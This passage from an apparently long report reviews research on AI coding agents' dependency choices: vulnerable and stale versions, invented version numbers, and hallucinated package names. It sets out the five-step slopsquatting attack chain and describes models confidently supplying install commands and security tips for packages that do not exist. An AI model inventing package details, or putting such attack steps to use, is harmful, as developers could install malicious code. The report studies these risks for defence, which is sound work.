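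Some of these dependencies never reached a project. In Twist and Zhang's sample, maintainers merged 57.4% of the agents' pull requests that added dependencies. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot (2026) counted 24,014 merged agent pull requests in AIDev, about 71% of the agents' total, and 5,081 merged human ones, about 77% of the human total.

### New projects

An agent working on an established project can use the packages already there, but one starting a new project has to choose them all. Agents now do much of the work on new projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents in use throughout its sample of newly created projects, and that they had built a large share of those projects almost entirely.

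Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini the same 100 programming tasks and asked for complete projects in Python, JavaScript or Java, with every dependency listed. Of the 300 projects, 68.3% ran on a clean machine without changes. They also reported that projects needed 13.5 times as many packages at run time as the agents had declared, typically 37 instead of three.

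That multiplier mostly reflects how packages in the registries depend on one another, because an installer fetches the same transitive dependencies whether an agent or a person requests a package. The study has no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether agents choose more packages, or packages with more dependencies, than people would.

The multiplier is also uncertain. In one chart, Vangala and colleagues give expansions of 2.5 times for Python, 1.0 for JavaScript and 9.5 for Java, but elsewhere they give 12.3, 9.7 and 18.4. The 13.5 figure is the simple average of the higher set, and the lower set averages 4.3. For JavaScript and Java, they counted the packages in the package manager's dependency tree, not the ones the program loaded.

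Two of the researchers, Vangala and Malik, later ran a larger study, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026). They gave each of the three agents 50 tasks in each of four languages and ran the Claude Code trials two more times, for 1,000 runs in all. They distinguished between the packages an agent declared, those the installer fetched and those the program loaded while running.

Arafat's study of popular existing packages offers a rough comparison: the average number of transitive dependencies per direct dependency. Adding one, to count the direct dependency itself, makes that ratio similar to the others.

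| Language | Vangala and colleagues, lower and higher figures | Vangala and Malik | Popular packages, from Arafat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2.5 / 12.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| JavaScript | 1.0 / 9.7 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Java | 9.5 / 18.4 | 4.0 | 25.7 |

In the newer study, the agents' Python projects expanded about as much as popular Python packages, and their Java projects expanded far less. Only their JavaScript projects expanded more, and differences in counting may explain that. Vangala and Malik left development tools out of the declared packages, then counted everything in the folder of installed packages, which normally includes those tools. Arafat included development tools among the direct dependencies, which makes the measured expansion smaller. These figures therefore give little reason to think that agents choose packages with unusually large dependency trees.

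Vangala and Malik found that agents often declare packages they don't need. They identified in advance a set of tasks that each language's standard library could handle alone. Claude Code added an outside package in 91.8% of these tasks, averaged across the four languages. Codex did so much less often in Python and JavaScript, but it added unnecessary libraries in more than half of the C++ tasks. The prompt asked for a file listing all dependencies, which may have encouraged the agents to list some. People also install libraries to save work, and the study does not measure how often they would have done so on these tasks.

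Claude Code also never declared exactly the same set of packages in all three independent attempts at a task. On average, the three attempts at a Python task declared 5.5 different packages in total, and only 0.2 appeared in all three. A team that vets the dependencies of a generated program and then generates it again may need to repeat most of the vetting.

#### Security instructions can add dependencies

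The wording of a request can also change the number of dependencies. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had Claude Code and Codex build each one twice, once from the specification alone and once with a fixed paragraph of security requirements added, such as hashing passwords and protecting login sessions.

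With the security paragraph, the average number of direct dependencies rose from 3.2 to 6.3 for Claude Code and from 3.0 to 6.5 for Codex. Some of the added packages served no purpose. Among the JavaScript applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 95% declared a login or session package with the paragraph, and 45% did without it. The agents apparently treated the security requirements as features to build.

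With the instructions, serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious advisories in their dependencies rose from 198 to 344. The average number of advisories per declared dependency barely changed, so the increase came from having more dependencies. Three of the newly added packages brought in vulnerable build tools, and these three accounted for all the advisories that came only from newly added packages.

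Twelve applications met the same requirements using alternatives without those build tools, and none had serious advisories. The 67 applications with at least one of the three packages averaged 5.1 serious advisories. The group of 12 is small, and Claude Code produced 11 of its applications, but naming suitable libraries in the prompt would be easy to try.

#### What a fair comparison would need

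None of these studies of generated projects includes programs that people wrote to the same specifications. Researchers could also compare existing projects. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) compared 335 vibe-coded repositories, whose owners had relied on an AI tool to write most of the code, with 335 others that had similar languages, creation dates, and numbers of commits and stars. It measured software tests, but the same design would work for dependencies.

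A fair comparison would also need to match programs by type. According to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), 96% of vibe-coded applications are web applications, mostly built with JavaScript or TypeScript and popular tools such as React. These would probably have more dependencies than an average program whether a person or an agent wrote them. Human-written projects for comparison are also becoming harder to identify because, according to *Agentic Very Much!*, much agent activity in new projects goes undetected.

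### Are programs accumulating more components?

Audits of commercial software show rapid growth in outside code. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) reports an average of 1,180 open-source components per application, up 30% from 911 a year earlier. The newer figure comes from 947 codebases that Black Duck audited between November 2024 and October 2025, many of them for mergers and acquisitions. The company inspects software for buyers and regulators, and it also sells tools for managing outside code.

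Black Duck links the growth in codebases partly to AI-assisted development, but it also mentions splitting applications into many small services. It does not compare companies that use AI tools with companies that don't. Each year's audits also cover different codebases, and the mix of industries changed.

The average number of files per codebase grew by 74%, much faster than the number of components, which grew by 30%. Components per file therefore fell by roughly a quarter (1.30 ÷ 1.74 ≈ 0.75), although Black Duck counts components by application and files by codebase. Programs apparently grew without relying more heavily on outside components for their size. This is consistent with AI tools increasing the total amount of code, but it does not suggest that they make each piece of code more dependent on packages.

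### A lower rate and a higher total

A project's exposure depends on the total number of packages that enter without a check:

unvetted additions = changes made × additions per change × share unchecked

According to Singla and colleagues' figures, an agent's pull request adds 0.7 dependencies on average, while a person's adds 4.5. If people checked the dependencies from both equally often, agents would have to open about six times as many pull requests as people to bring in the same number of unvetted packages. If the unchecked share were twice as high for agents, they would need to open only about three times as many.

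In a project that uses both, the number of packages added depends partly on whether agents' pull requests replace people's or add to them. Extra pull requests increase the total even if each one adds few packages, but replacing people's pull requests with agents' could reduce it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77% after projects with no earlier sign of AI use adopted agents. Projects that already used AI-equipped code editors showed no clear change in either. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted agents, and found that agent-assisted commits were larger than those people wrote alone.

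Suppose a team of people makes 100 changes a month and leaves 20% of the new dependencies unchecked. At 4.5 new dependencies per change, they add 450 a month, of which 90 are unchecked. The team then adopts agents and makes 136 changes a month, half of them by agents. People still leave 20% of their new dependencies unchecked, but 80% of those added by agents go unchecked. People now add 306 dependencies in 68 changes, and agents add about 48 in the other 68. The total falls by 21%, to 354, but the number of unchecked dependencies rises by 10%, to about 99.

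The percentages of unchecked dependencies in this example are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 40% of the agents' additions went unchecked, the number of unchecked dependencies would fall to about 80. Evidence on how closely people review agents' work therefore matters as much as evidence on how many packages agents add.

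## Do AI models choose versions with known flaws?

A model that writes a version number from memory often picks an old release, and old releases tend to have known flaws. An agent that lets a package manager choose the version mostly avoids this problem. This difference may help explain why tests of models without tools find known flaws in about half of the models' answers, while Singla and colleagues found them in only 2.46% of the versions that agents chose in real pull requests, compared with 1.64% for people.

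Models favour old releases because their output resembles their training text, and a release that has been out for years appears in far more manifests, tutorials and forum answers than one from last month. Researchers have also had more time to find flaws in older releases. Version 2.31.0 of the Python library requests fixed a security flaw when it came out in May 2023. Researchers later found other flaws in it, but a manifest that names 2.31.0 carries no warning about them. Without tools, a model cannot check the version number against a current database of known flaws.

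### The PinTrace study

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with PinTrace, a benchmark of 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The questions date from 2020 to the start of 2026 and cover 267 libraries, each with a recorded flaw in at least one version. The researchers gave the questions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all older than today's best.

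The study used two prompts, one for code and a manifest, and the other for code with a version number in a comment beside each imported library. The models gave versions for 27% to 95% of library uses in comments, but only 6% to 59% in manifests. GPT-5.4 had the widest gap, with 95% in comments and 6% in manifests.

The researchers then checked whether each version existed on PyPI and whether OSV, a public database of flaws, listed any flaws in that version as of February 2026. To test compatibility, they installed the chosen versions together in a clean Python 3.12 environment and ran a type checker, which can detect calls to functions missing from a version. They also ran 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with tests, to see whether the code worked.

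With the comment prompt, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks involved at least one version with a known flaw, depending on the model. Between 72% and 91% of these flaws, again depending on the model, were public before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The models also tended to choose the same releases. Version 2.31.0 made up 75% of the version numbers they gave for the requests library, and 1.24.3 made up 43% of those for numpy, a library for numerical work.

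The median version each model chose was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cutoff. Qwen3.5 had the most recent cutoff, January 2026, but its median version dated from June 2023. More recent training data therefore did not reliably lead to more recent versions. The exact gaps are uncertain because the researchers obtained several of the cutoffs by prompting the models.

#### How much comes from the models' own choices?

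By the paper's definition, the 36.7% to 55.7% range is a share of all 1,000 tasks, although the paper's summary presents it as a share of the tasks in which models specified versions. If a model gave no version for a package, the researchers assumed the newest release available in February 2026.

For example, version 6.0.1 of Django, a web framework, was the most common flawed version in the results, appearing 400 times across all ten models. It came out in January 2026, after nearly all the models' cutoffs, so in most of those cases the model probably gave no version for Django and the researchers' rule filled in 6.0.1.

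GPT-5.4's manifests help to separate the two effects. They left out 94% of the versions, so nearly every package counted as the newest release, yet 28.1% of the tasks still had a known flaw. Asking for versions in comments raised the share to 46.2%, so the model's own choices seem to account for about 18 percentage points. Someone who had installed the newest version of everything that month would also have had most of the remaining flaws. All these rates are higher because the researchers left out questions about libraries with no recorded flaws.

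#### Versions that do not install

Many of the chosen versions did not work with the code. With the comment prompt, 20% to 63% of the tasks passed both the installation and the type check. Nine of the ten models passed the BigCodeBench tests in fewer than 20% of tasks, mostly because the packages would not install. Some old packages needed distutils, a component that Python dropped in version 3.12. When the researchers repeated the installation and type check on the BigCodeBench tasks with Python 3.10 instead of 3.12, DeepSeek V3.2's pass rate rose from 34% to 91%.

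Wang and colleagues tested whether the versions or the code caused the failures by keeping the code unchanged and trying releases up to three steps older or newer. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of the failed tasks they examined, depending on the model.

A flawed version puts people at risk only if it can be installed. Only 7.6% to 26.3% of the tasks both had a known flaw and passed the installation and type check. However, a developer who sees an installation error may try another old version.

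### What a recorded flaw means for a program

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model wrote plausible code for a task that needed the cryptography package and named version 41.0.3 in a comment. That version installs without warning but has seven recorded flaws.

Whether those flaws matter depends on what the program does. One can crash a program that loads certificates in the PKCS#7 format, but it wouldn't affect a script that only encrypts files. Another may let an attacker decrypt recorded traffic to servers that use an older method of exchanging keys. Version 41.0.6 fixes the crash, but the second flaw remains until version 42.0.0.

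A small update often leaves some flaws in place. For 95% of the flawed versions in the study, every release with the same major version number (the first number) had at least one recorded flaw. Requiring a release with no recorded flaws is a strict standard, because a team may only need to fix the one flaw that affects its program. Such a release existed for 91% of the libraries, but a team might have to change its code to use it.

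Endor Labs (2025), a company that sells dependency security tools, says that fewer than 9.5% of vulnerabilities are exploitable. The claim comes from an advertisement for a product that helps customers prove that warnings are false alarms. *The AI Coding Arms Race is Transforming Software*, a Modern CTO podcast episode with the company's research lead, makes the equivalent claim that 90% of security issues are in code that the program does not use.

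Even if 9.5% is right for a single flaw, a version can have several. If each of the seven flaws in cryptography 41.0.3 had an independent 9.5% chance of being exploitable in a given program, the chance that at least one was exploitable would be

1 − (1 − 0.095)^7 ≈ 50%

The true figure is probably lower, because a program that avoids one risky part of a package may avoid several flaws at once. But Wang and colleagues checked only the packages that the models' code used directly, so they missed any flaws in transitive dependencies.

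### Supplying safe versions from outside

Wang and colleagues tried three changes to the comment prompt. In the first, they told the model to avoid versions with known flaws. In the second, they supplied a version for each library, normally the newest one with no recorded flaw, or generally the one with the fewest flaws if no such release existed. In the third, they also gave the model descriptions of the library's functions, which made little further difference.

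The table shows the percentage of tasks with at least one known-vulnerable version.

| Model | Manifest prompt | Comment prompt | Comment prompt with safety instruction | Comment prompt with versions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.1 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6 | 50.7 | 51.9 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.2 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 |
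| Kimi K2.5 | 35.6 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 36.9 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 36.9 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.3 | 36.7 | 36.8 | 23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 30.6 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 19.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.8 | 51.7 | 49.9 | 27.6 |

The safety instruction hardly helped because it did not tell the models which versions were flawed. Wang and colleagues think the models cannot connect a version number with its recorded flaws while writing code, even when the flaws were public before the cutoff. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) supports this. In every run, the agents it tested installed known-vulnerable versions listed in a project's manifest, although the underlying models could describe the flaws when asked directly.

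Supplying safe versions was partly bound to improve the results, because the researchers used the same database to choose those versions and to grade the answers. The improvement mainly shows that the models usually use a version they are given. Some flaws remained because about 9% of the libraries had no release without known flaws and the models added libraries that were not on the list.

Supplying versions also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on the BigCodeBench tests from 7% to 46%. GPT-5.4's fell slightly, from 49% to 47%, but the versions it had originally chosen had rarely caused installation failures.

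### Invented version numbers and the industry figures

Models also specify versions that do not exist. With the comment prompt, the ten models in the PinTrace study produced 2,757 such version numbers, roughly one in seven of those they gave. For example, several models specified opencv-python 4.8.0, but the real releases have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74.

An invented version is normally less dangerous than an invented package name, which anyone can register. Only someone with publishing rights to the package can create the missing version, so installation usually fails with an error.

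#### Sonatype's upgrade tests

The best-known figure for invented versions is 27.76%, from Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*. The company asked GPT-5 to recommend an upgrade version for each of 36,870 dependencies from customers' applications. According to Sonatype's *Methodology*, these were direct dependencies from scans made between June and August 2025, and the model gave a version, a confidence level and a short reason for each. GPT-5 had no access to a registry.

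GPT-5 invented versions far more often when it stated lower confidence. It invented 1.7% of the versions it gave with high confidence, 19.2% of those with medium confidence and 47.4% of those with low confidence. Ignoring the low-confidence answers would have cut the overall rate from 27.8% to about 18%.

Following GPT-5's advice still improved the average application's security score, though by less than half as much as moving everything to the newest release. The advice made 345 components less secure, just under 1% of the total. GPT-5 also recommended color 5.0.1, a malicious release from the attack on chalk and debug in September 2025. Sonatype says the attack happened after the model's training cutoff, so the model had probably extrapolated the next version number in the series, which an attacker then used.

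Sonatype sells a service that supplies version information to AI tools, and its upgrade strategies did best in the comparison. Sonatype reports that these strategies never recommended a version that does not exist, but the same should be true of any tool that chooses from a registry's list of releases.

Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, tested seven models on about 37,000 components. The best model invented about 6% of versions. Newer models advised keeping the current version in about a third of cases, compared with 17% for earlier ones. Sonatype treats this caution as a hidden risk because the three most cautious models left roughly 800 to 900 serious flaws in place. However, 93% to 95% of the recommendations to keep a version concerned components with no known flaw.

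Sonatype also gave GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, access to its lookup service and tested it on 397 difficult components. The share of invented versions fell from 88.9% to 6.8%. Claude Opus 4.6, without the service, invented 32.0%. Sonatype had deliberately included about 220 components for which Nano had previously invented versions, so the 88.9% is a poor measure of the model's ordinary performance. The test shows the value of current data, but not whether a small model uses it as well as a large one, because the larger models did not get the lookup service.

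#### Endor Labs' "one in five"

In *State of Dependency Management 2025*, written for Endor Labs, Plate and Compagna (2025) report that only one in five dependency versions recommended by AI coding assistants was safe. By their count, 49% had known vulnerabilities and 34% did not exist, which leaves 17% with neither problem.

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has also written with Endor Labs, reports that the researchers tested Cursor, an AI code editor, using three models, with and without tools. The share of invented versions ranged from 15.5% to 33.7%. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* gives a range of 44% to 49% for versions with known flaws. The headline figures are therefore the worst results in these ranges, and "one in five" may not describe all three models.

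With security tools, the share of safe versions rose from about 20% to 57%. Endor Labs sells such tools, but its result is in the same direction as that of Wang and colleagues' experiment. Endor Labs counts a version as safe if it exists and has no known vulnerability, so many of the versions it counts as unsafe would contain only flaws that the company elsewhere says are not exploitable.

### Agents that can look up versions

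Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested newer models working as agents that could run commands and query registries. They wrote 60 tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning dependencies, ten for each of six package ecosystems. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, attempted each task three times. The researchers called a result stale if the manifest did not allow the newest release of the expected package.

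Opus produced a stale result in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek in 39%. Neither produced one for npm or PyPI, where the agents usually ran an install command that fetched the newest version. The npm result is based on only nine runs for Opus and eight for DeepSeek, because the agents did not add the package in the other runs.

Most of the stale results came from GitHub Actions, a service for automated builds that has no install command to look up versions. All 30 of each agent's GitHub Actions runs were stale. For example, the agents named version 4 of a common build step when version 7 was available. Without GitHub Actions, the stale share falls to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

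For Java, Opus checked Maven Central before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs and chose stale versions in six. DeepSeek checked in 14 runs and chose stale versions in 19. Some old versions were deliberate. For example, one task required an old version of Java, so both agents usually chose an older release of the Kotlin language that still worked with it.

YUL, the researchers' tool, checks each dependency before the agent can save it to the manifest. If the version is stale, it blocks the change and gives the agent the version to use. Among runs that involved a stale version, the agents then ended on the newest release in 93% of those with Opus and 96% of those with DeepSeek. In 11 runs, DeepSeek's reasoning treated the correction as a possible prompt injection, a hostile instruction hidden in text that an agent reads. The newer versions were not in DeepSeek's training data, and in one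 run its reasoning concluded that version 7 of a build step did not exist.

Sharma and colleagues did not check whether the stale versions had known flaws, so their percentages are not comparable with those from PinTrace or Endor Labs. They also did not have people attempt the same tasks. They cite earlier research in which 81.5% of the systems studied kept outdated dependencies, and an industry report that the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. Those dependencies had mostly become outdated after someone chose them, whereas an agent that relies on memory can add a version that is already years old.

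YUL's rule can also make a project less secure, because the newest release can be malicious. While the bad LiteLLM releases were on PyPI in March 2026, the rule would have blocked a manifest that pinned a safe older version and would have instructed the agent to install a malicious one.

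## What happens when a model names a package that does not exist?

Usually the installation just fails, because the registry has nothing under that name. However, anyone can register an unused name, including an attacker.

Package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist. Attackers can exploit it by slopsquatting, which means registering a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent and relying on people to trust the model's mistake. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting". Typosquatting relies on people's spelling mistakes instead.

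The attack does harm only if a whole chain of events occurs. These steps are adapted from Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*:

1. An attacker puts many programming questions to a model and notes which packages in its answers do not exist.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names, and the registry neither blocks nor removes it.
3. A developer asks a similar question, and the model gives the same name.
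4. The developer or a coding agent installs the package.
5. The malicious code runs on a machine that holds something worth stealing.

The first two steps are cheap, since registration is free and Churilov's roughly 200,000 test questions cost about $1,160. The third step depends on models inventing the same names again, which they often do. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) reports that when researchers ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

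### How often models invent names

The usual baseline for how often this happens comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, and checked the package names against lists from PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Together the models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of those names were each produced by only one model.

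Overall, 19.7% of the packages the models named did not exist. This figure describes models from 2023 and 2024, but Churchill (2026) still used it in August 2026 for the headline *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*. It is also so close to the open models' average that those models must have supplied most of the packages.

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. About half the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest. In November Churilov checked the names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as missing only if every check failed to find it. A name still counted as invented if somebody registered the package after the model named it.

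The table shows the percentage of package mentions that were invented, and the percentage of answers with at least one invented package.

| Model | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | All mentions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
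| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, did about as well as Gemini and GPT. Churilov concludes that the leading open models have caught up with the leading commercial ones. Small models are still much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with under two billion parameters, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. The problem also occurs in Rust, as *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines.

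#### Why the corrected rates are lower

Churilov's earlier versions compared names with fixed package lists from 2025 and treated every name in an import statement as a package name. In Python the two can differ. For example, `import cv2` is correct, but the package that provides cv2 is opencv-python.

Correcting the method lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. Across the five models, it removed 1,592 of the 7,955 mentions that had been counted as invented names. Of these, 906 were import names of real packages, 305 were names that the registries would not accept, and 299 were names of packages that already existed when the model named them. The rest were mostly names whose status Churilov could not determine.

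Other studies have to avoid similar mistakes. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, counting modules that come with Python as missing packages would have raised the average from 24.7% to 32.3%.

The correction also makes the results harder to compare with those from 2024, because Spracklen and colleagues' figures probably include some of the same errors and nobody has corrected them in the same way. With the old method, the 2026 answers give rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, no better overall than the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024. Outdated package lists inflate the 2026 figures somewhat, but the leading commercial models may have improved very little on these prompts. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

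### Names that several models invent

Attackers gain more from invented names that recur than from a high overall rate of invention. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and all five models produced the same 104 of them (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm). Those 104 are under 5% of the distinct names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

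Churilov suggests that models learn the same mistakes from the same tutorials, or apply a naming pattern too widely. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to load @opentelemetry/auto, which does not exist, alongside the real package @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node. Outsiders cannot register the invented name because they do not own the @opentelemetry prefix.

Four of the 104 names have a protected prefix like this one. PyPI also prohibits some names, and its security team told Churilov that 41 of the names on an earlier, longer list were open to registration. Another 54 of the 104 differ by one character from the name of an existing package, so ordinary checks for typosquatting might catch them.

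### Does anyone register the invented names?

Churilov meant to keep the list of shared names private, but published it by mistake on 30 April 2026, a day after sending it to PyPI and the security company Socket. It stayed online until 7 November. Churilov then used the mistake to test whether people had registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones.

Over about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. They registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. The main comparison, which Churilov planned before checking the registries, matched published names with similar names that exactly four of the models had invented. People had registered none of the 87 published names there and two of the 101 others.

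Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but the comparison was small. Churilov calculates that it could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 10.5%. The 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but a rise from 1% to 3.5% would still more than triple the rate. Few attackers may have seen the list, since Churilov knows of only one public copy made by somebody else and 20 downloads of one archived copy.

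Of the 24 newly registered names that had not been published, one had carried malware, which npm removed, and another was a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22 packages. Somebody registered one of the published names, but that package was empty. Some of these registrations may have had nothing to do with AI, because people also choose plausible names for legitimate projects. To estimate how many, a study would need to track equally plausible names that models do not invent.

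The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. The registries had removed the malware, and npm had put placeholders under its 13 names, which should stop attackers from reusing them. The original attackers may have chosen these names because models invent them, or they may have been ordinary typosquatters counting on human mistakes.

These results allow a rough estimate of how often a model without tools names a package that turns malicious within six months:

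share of mentions that are invented × share of invented names that turn malicious

Across the five models, about 4.4% of package mentions were invented. If all the invented names come up equally often, about one mention in 52,000 would be of a malicious package if only one of the 2,282 names were malicious, and about one in 2,250 if all 22 uninspected packages were malicious too. But an attacker who could register the 100 shared names without a protected prefix would cover about 1.8% of all package mentions, or one in 57. The risk is currently low because attackers have registered few of these names, and it could rise quickly if they registered more.

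### Looking for a victim

As of December 2026 there seems to be no publicly documented victim of slopsquatting, and the best-known cases are experiments. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how the security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted which invented package names recurred. One was a wrong name for a tool from Hugging Face, the AI model-sharing platform. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it received about 30,000 downloads in three months. According to Aikido, the Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the invented command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

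Aikido describes the downloads as authentic, but a download count does not reveal how many people were following a model's advice.

In January 2026, Aikido's researcher Charlie Eriksen registered an invented npm package name that coding agents were already trying to run. Nobody had planted the name deliberately. Xygeni reports that it had spread to 237 repositories through AI-generated instructions for agents. If an attacker had registered it first, agents would have installed the attacker's package.

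The closest case to a real attack is a near miss that Churchill describes at the software firm Softjourn. A coding agent recommended a package whose name it had invented, and an attacker had already published malware under that name. Softjourn required its engineers to check every AI-recommended package by hand. The engineer who checked this one found that its public repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it. The account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence even of an attempted attack.

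It is harder to tell whether a larger campaign exploited package hallucination. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours in August 2026, under plausible names of the kind that models invent. The packages installed one program for stealing data and another for controlling the computer remotely. An ordinary typosquatter would also want plausible names, so to show a link to hallucination, researchers would need evidence that models had suggested those names and that people had installed the packages as a result.

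Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers have also used invented names, in a demonstration, to run code through popular AI assistants.

Real attacks that exploit package names invented by models could easily go unrecognized, because an investigator may find a malicious package in a manifest without any record of whether a person, a tutorial or a model first suggested it.

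### How the prompt changes the rate

Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, which mostly involve well-known libraries. After matching import names to package names, they found no invented packages in the 1,134 answers. They then wrote 100 prompts that asked for obscure or fictional libraries, often by name. Of the 600 answers, 244 imported a package that did not exist.

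Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, saw a similar rise with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run on a developer's own machine. They wrote 300 Python prompts and built a system that flags suspicious packages and asks the model to try again. After the second attempt, the model's answer still included a flagged package in 0% to 10% of cases on several routine kinds of task, compared with 40% to 73% on the prompts most likely to make it name a false package. Some of the adversarial prompts supplied a package name, while others asked for something like the newest and most capable library for a job.

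About half of the flagged names already existed on PyPI, so these percentages include real packages as well as invented ones. They also come from groups of at most 30 prompts each.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested 17 open models on 270 impossible requests, 12 of which named an npm package that does not exist. In one example, 16 of the 17 models accepted a nonexistent package that supposedly loads a program's settings from a file. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip for it.

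That prompt was typical, since ten of the 12 prompts fooled at least 16 models. The models wrote code for the false npm packages 94% of the time, but a misspelled name of a real package fooled them only 14% of the time. Some answers warned that a request might be impossible but complied anyway, and Dasu and colleagues counted those as failures. They did not test any closed commercial models.

The wording of the request also seemed to affect how often the models failed. Across all 270 requests, they failed on 64% of those presented as work on internal documentation and 43% of those presented as a learner's question. Each request appeared in only one wording, so differences in what was requested may explain part of the gap.

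A test that puts a false package name in the prompt measures whether a model notices it, whereas Churilov measured how often models invent such names themselves. Invented names made up 2.3% and 3.1% of package mentions for the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% and 5.4% for the two sets that a language model wrote.

Developers have little reason to ask for a package that doesn't exist in an ordinary conversation, but they might copy its name from a project's instructions, as could have happened with Alibaba's. The results from Dasu and colleagues suggest that many models would then accept the name.

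### Looking up the name

Looking up each name in the registry before installing the package catches names that nobody has registered, but installing those would have failed anyway. Once an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds and gives no warning. A lookup is still useful before a name goes into a manifest or public instructions, because somebody could later register an unregistered name.

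A model can also name a package that exists but is the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had cited as examples of names that models invent, and found all four on PyPI. One of them, tabula, formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py, an unrelated project.

Some detectors therefore also check a package's history. Hillah and colleagues' system flags a recently registered package if it has only one release, no named author or almost no description. In their test, it flagged two registered packages that a simple lookup would have passed, and gave each a 30% probability of being a problem. The researchers do not accuse either project of wrongdoing, since a legitimate new project can look the same.

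Attackers can also make a package look more established. Raj and Sahu's detector relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package linked to GitHub, and a rule using only two features worked equally well. An attacker can add a GitHub link in minutes. A cooldown, which is a waiting period before installing new packages, helps against names registered very recently but not against those an attacker registered months ago.

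### Allowing only real names

Other remedies try to stop the model from producing a false name. One is retrieval, which adds relevant real package names to the prompt. Another is to ask the model to check its own answer. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared both with their own tool of the same name on five models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. The table shows the percentage of recommended packages that did not exist.

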